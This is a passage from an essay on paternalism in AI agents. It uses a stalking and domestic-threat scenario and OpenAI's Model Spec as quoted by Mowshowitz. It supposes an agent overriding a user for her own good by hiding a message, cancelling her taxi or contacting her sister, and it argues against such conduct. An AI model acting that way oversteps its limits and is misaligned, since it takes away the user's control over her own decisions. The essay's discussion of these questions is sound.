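Paternalism means interfering with people for their own good. An agent that refuses to track the worried man's partner isn't being paternalistic toward him, because the refusal protects her. The same is true of a locksmith who refuses to let him into her apartment.

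The objection is stronger when the agent refuses something that mainly affects the user. OpenAI's new Model Spec, as Mowshowitz quotes it, warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". He summarizes the company's position as letting the model warn people about a bad decision but leaving the decision to them.

Suppose the threatened woman decides to meet her former partner in a café to collect her passport. If her agent thinks this is a terrible idea, it should tell her why. It can suggest that she send a friend instead or ask the police to come along. It shouldn't try to stop her by hiding his message, cancelling her taxi or calling her sister. If she still wants to go, it should help her choose a busy place, arrange a time to check in with someone she trusts, and ask what she wants it to do if she doesn't answer.
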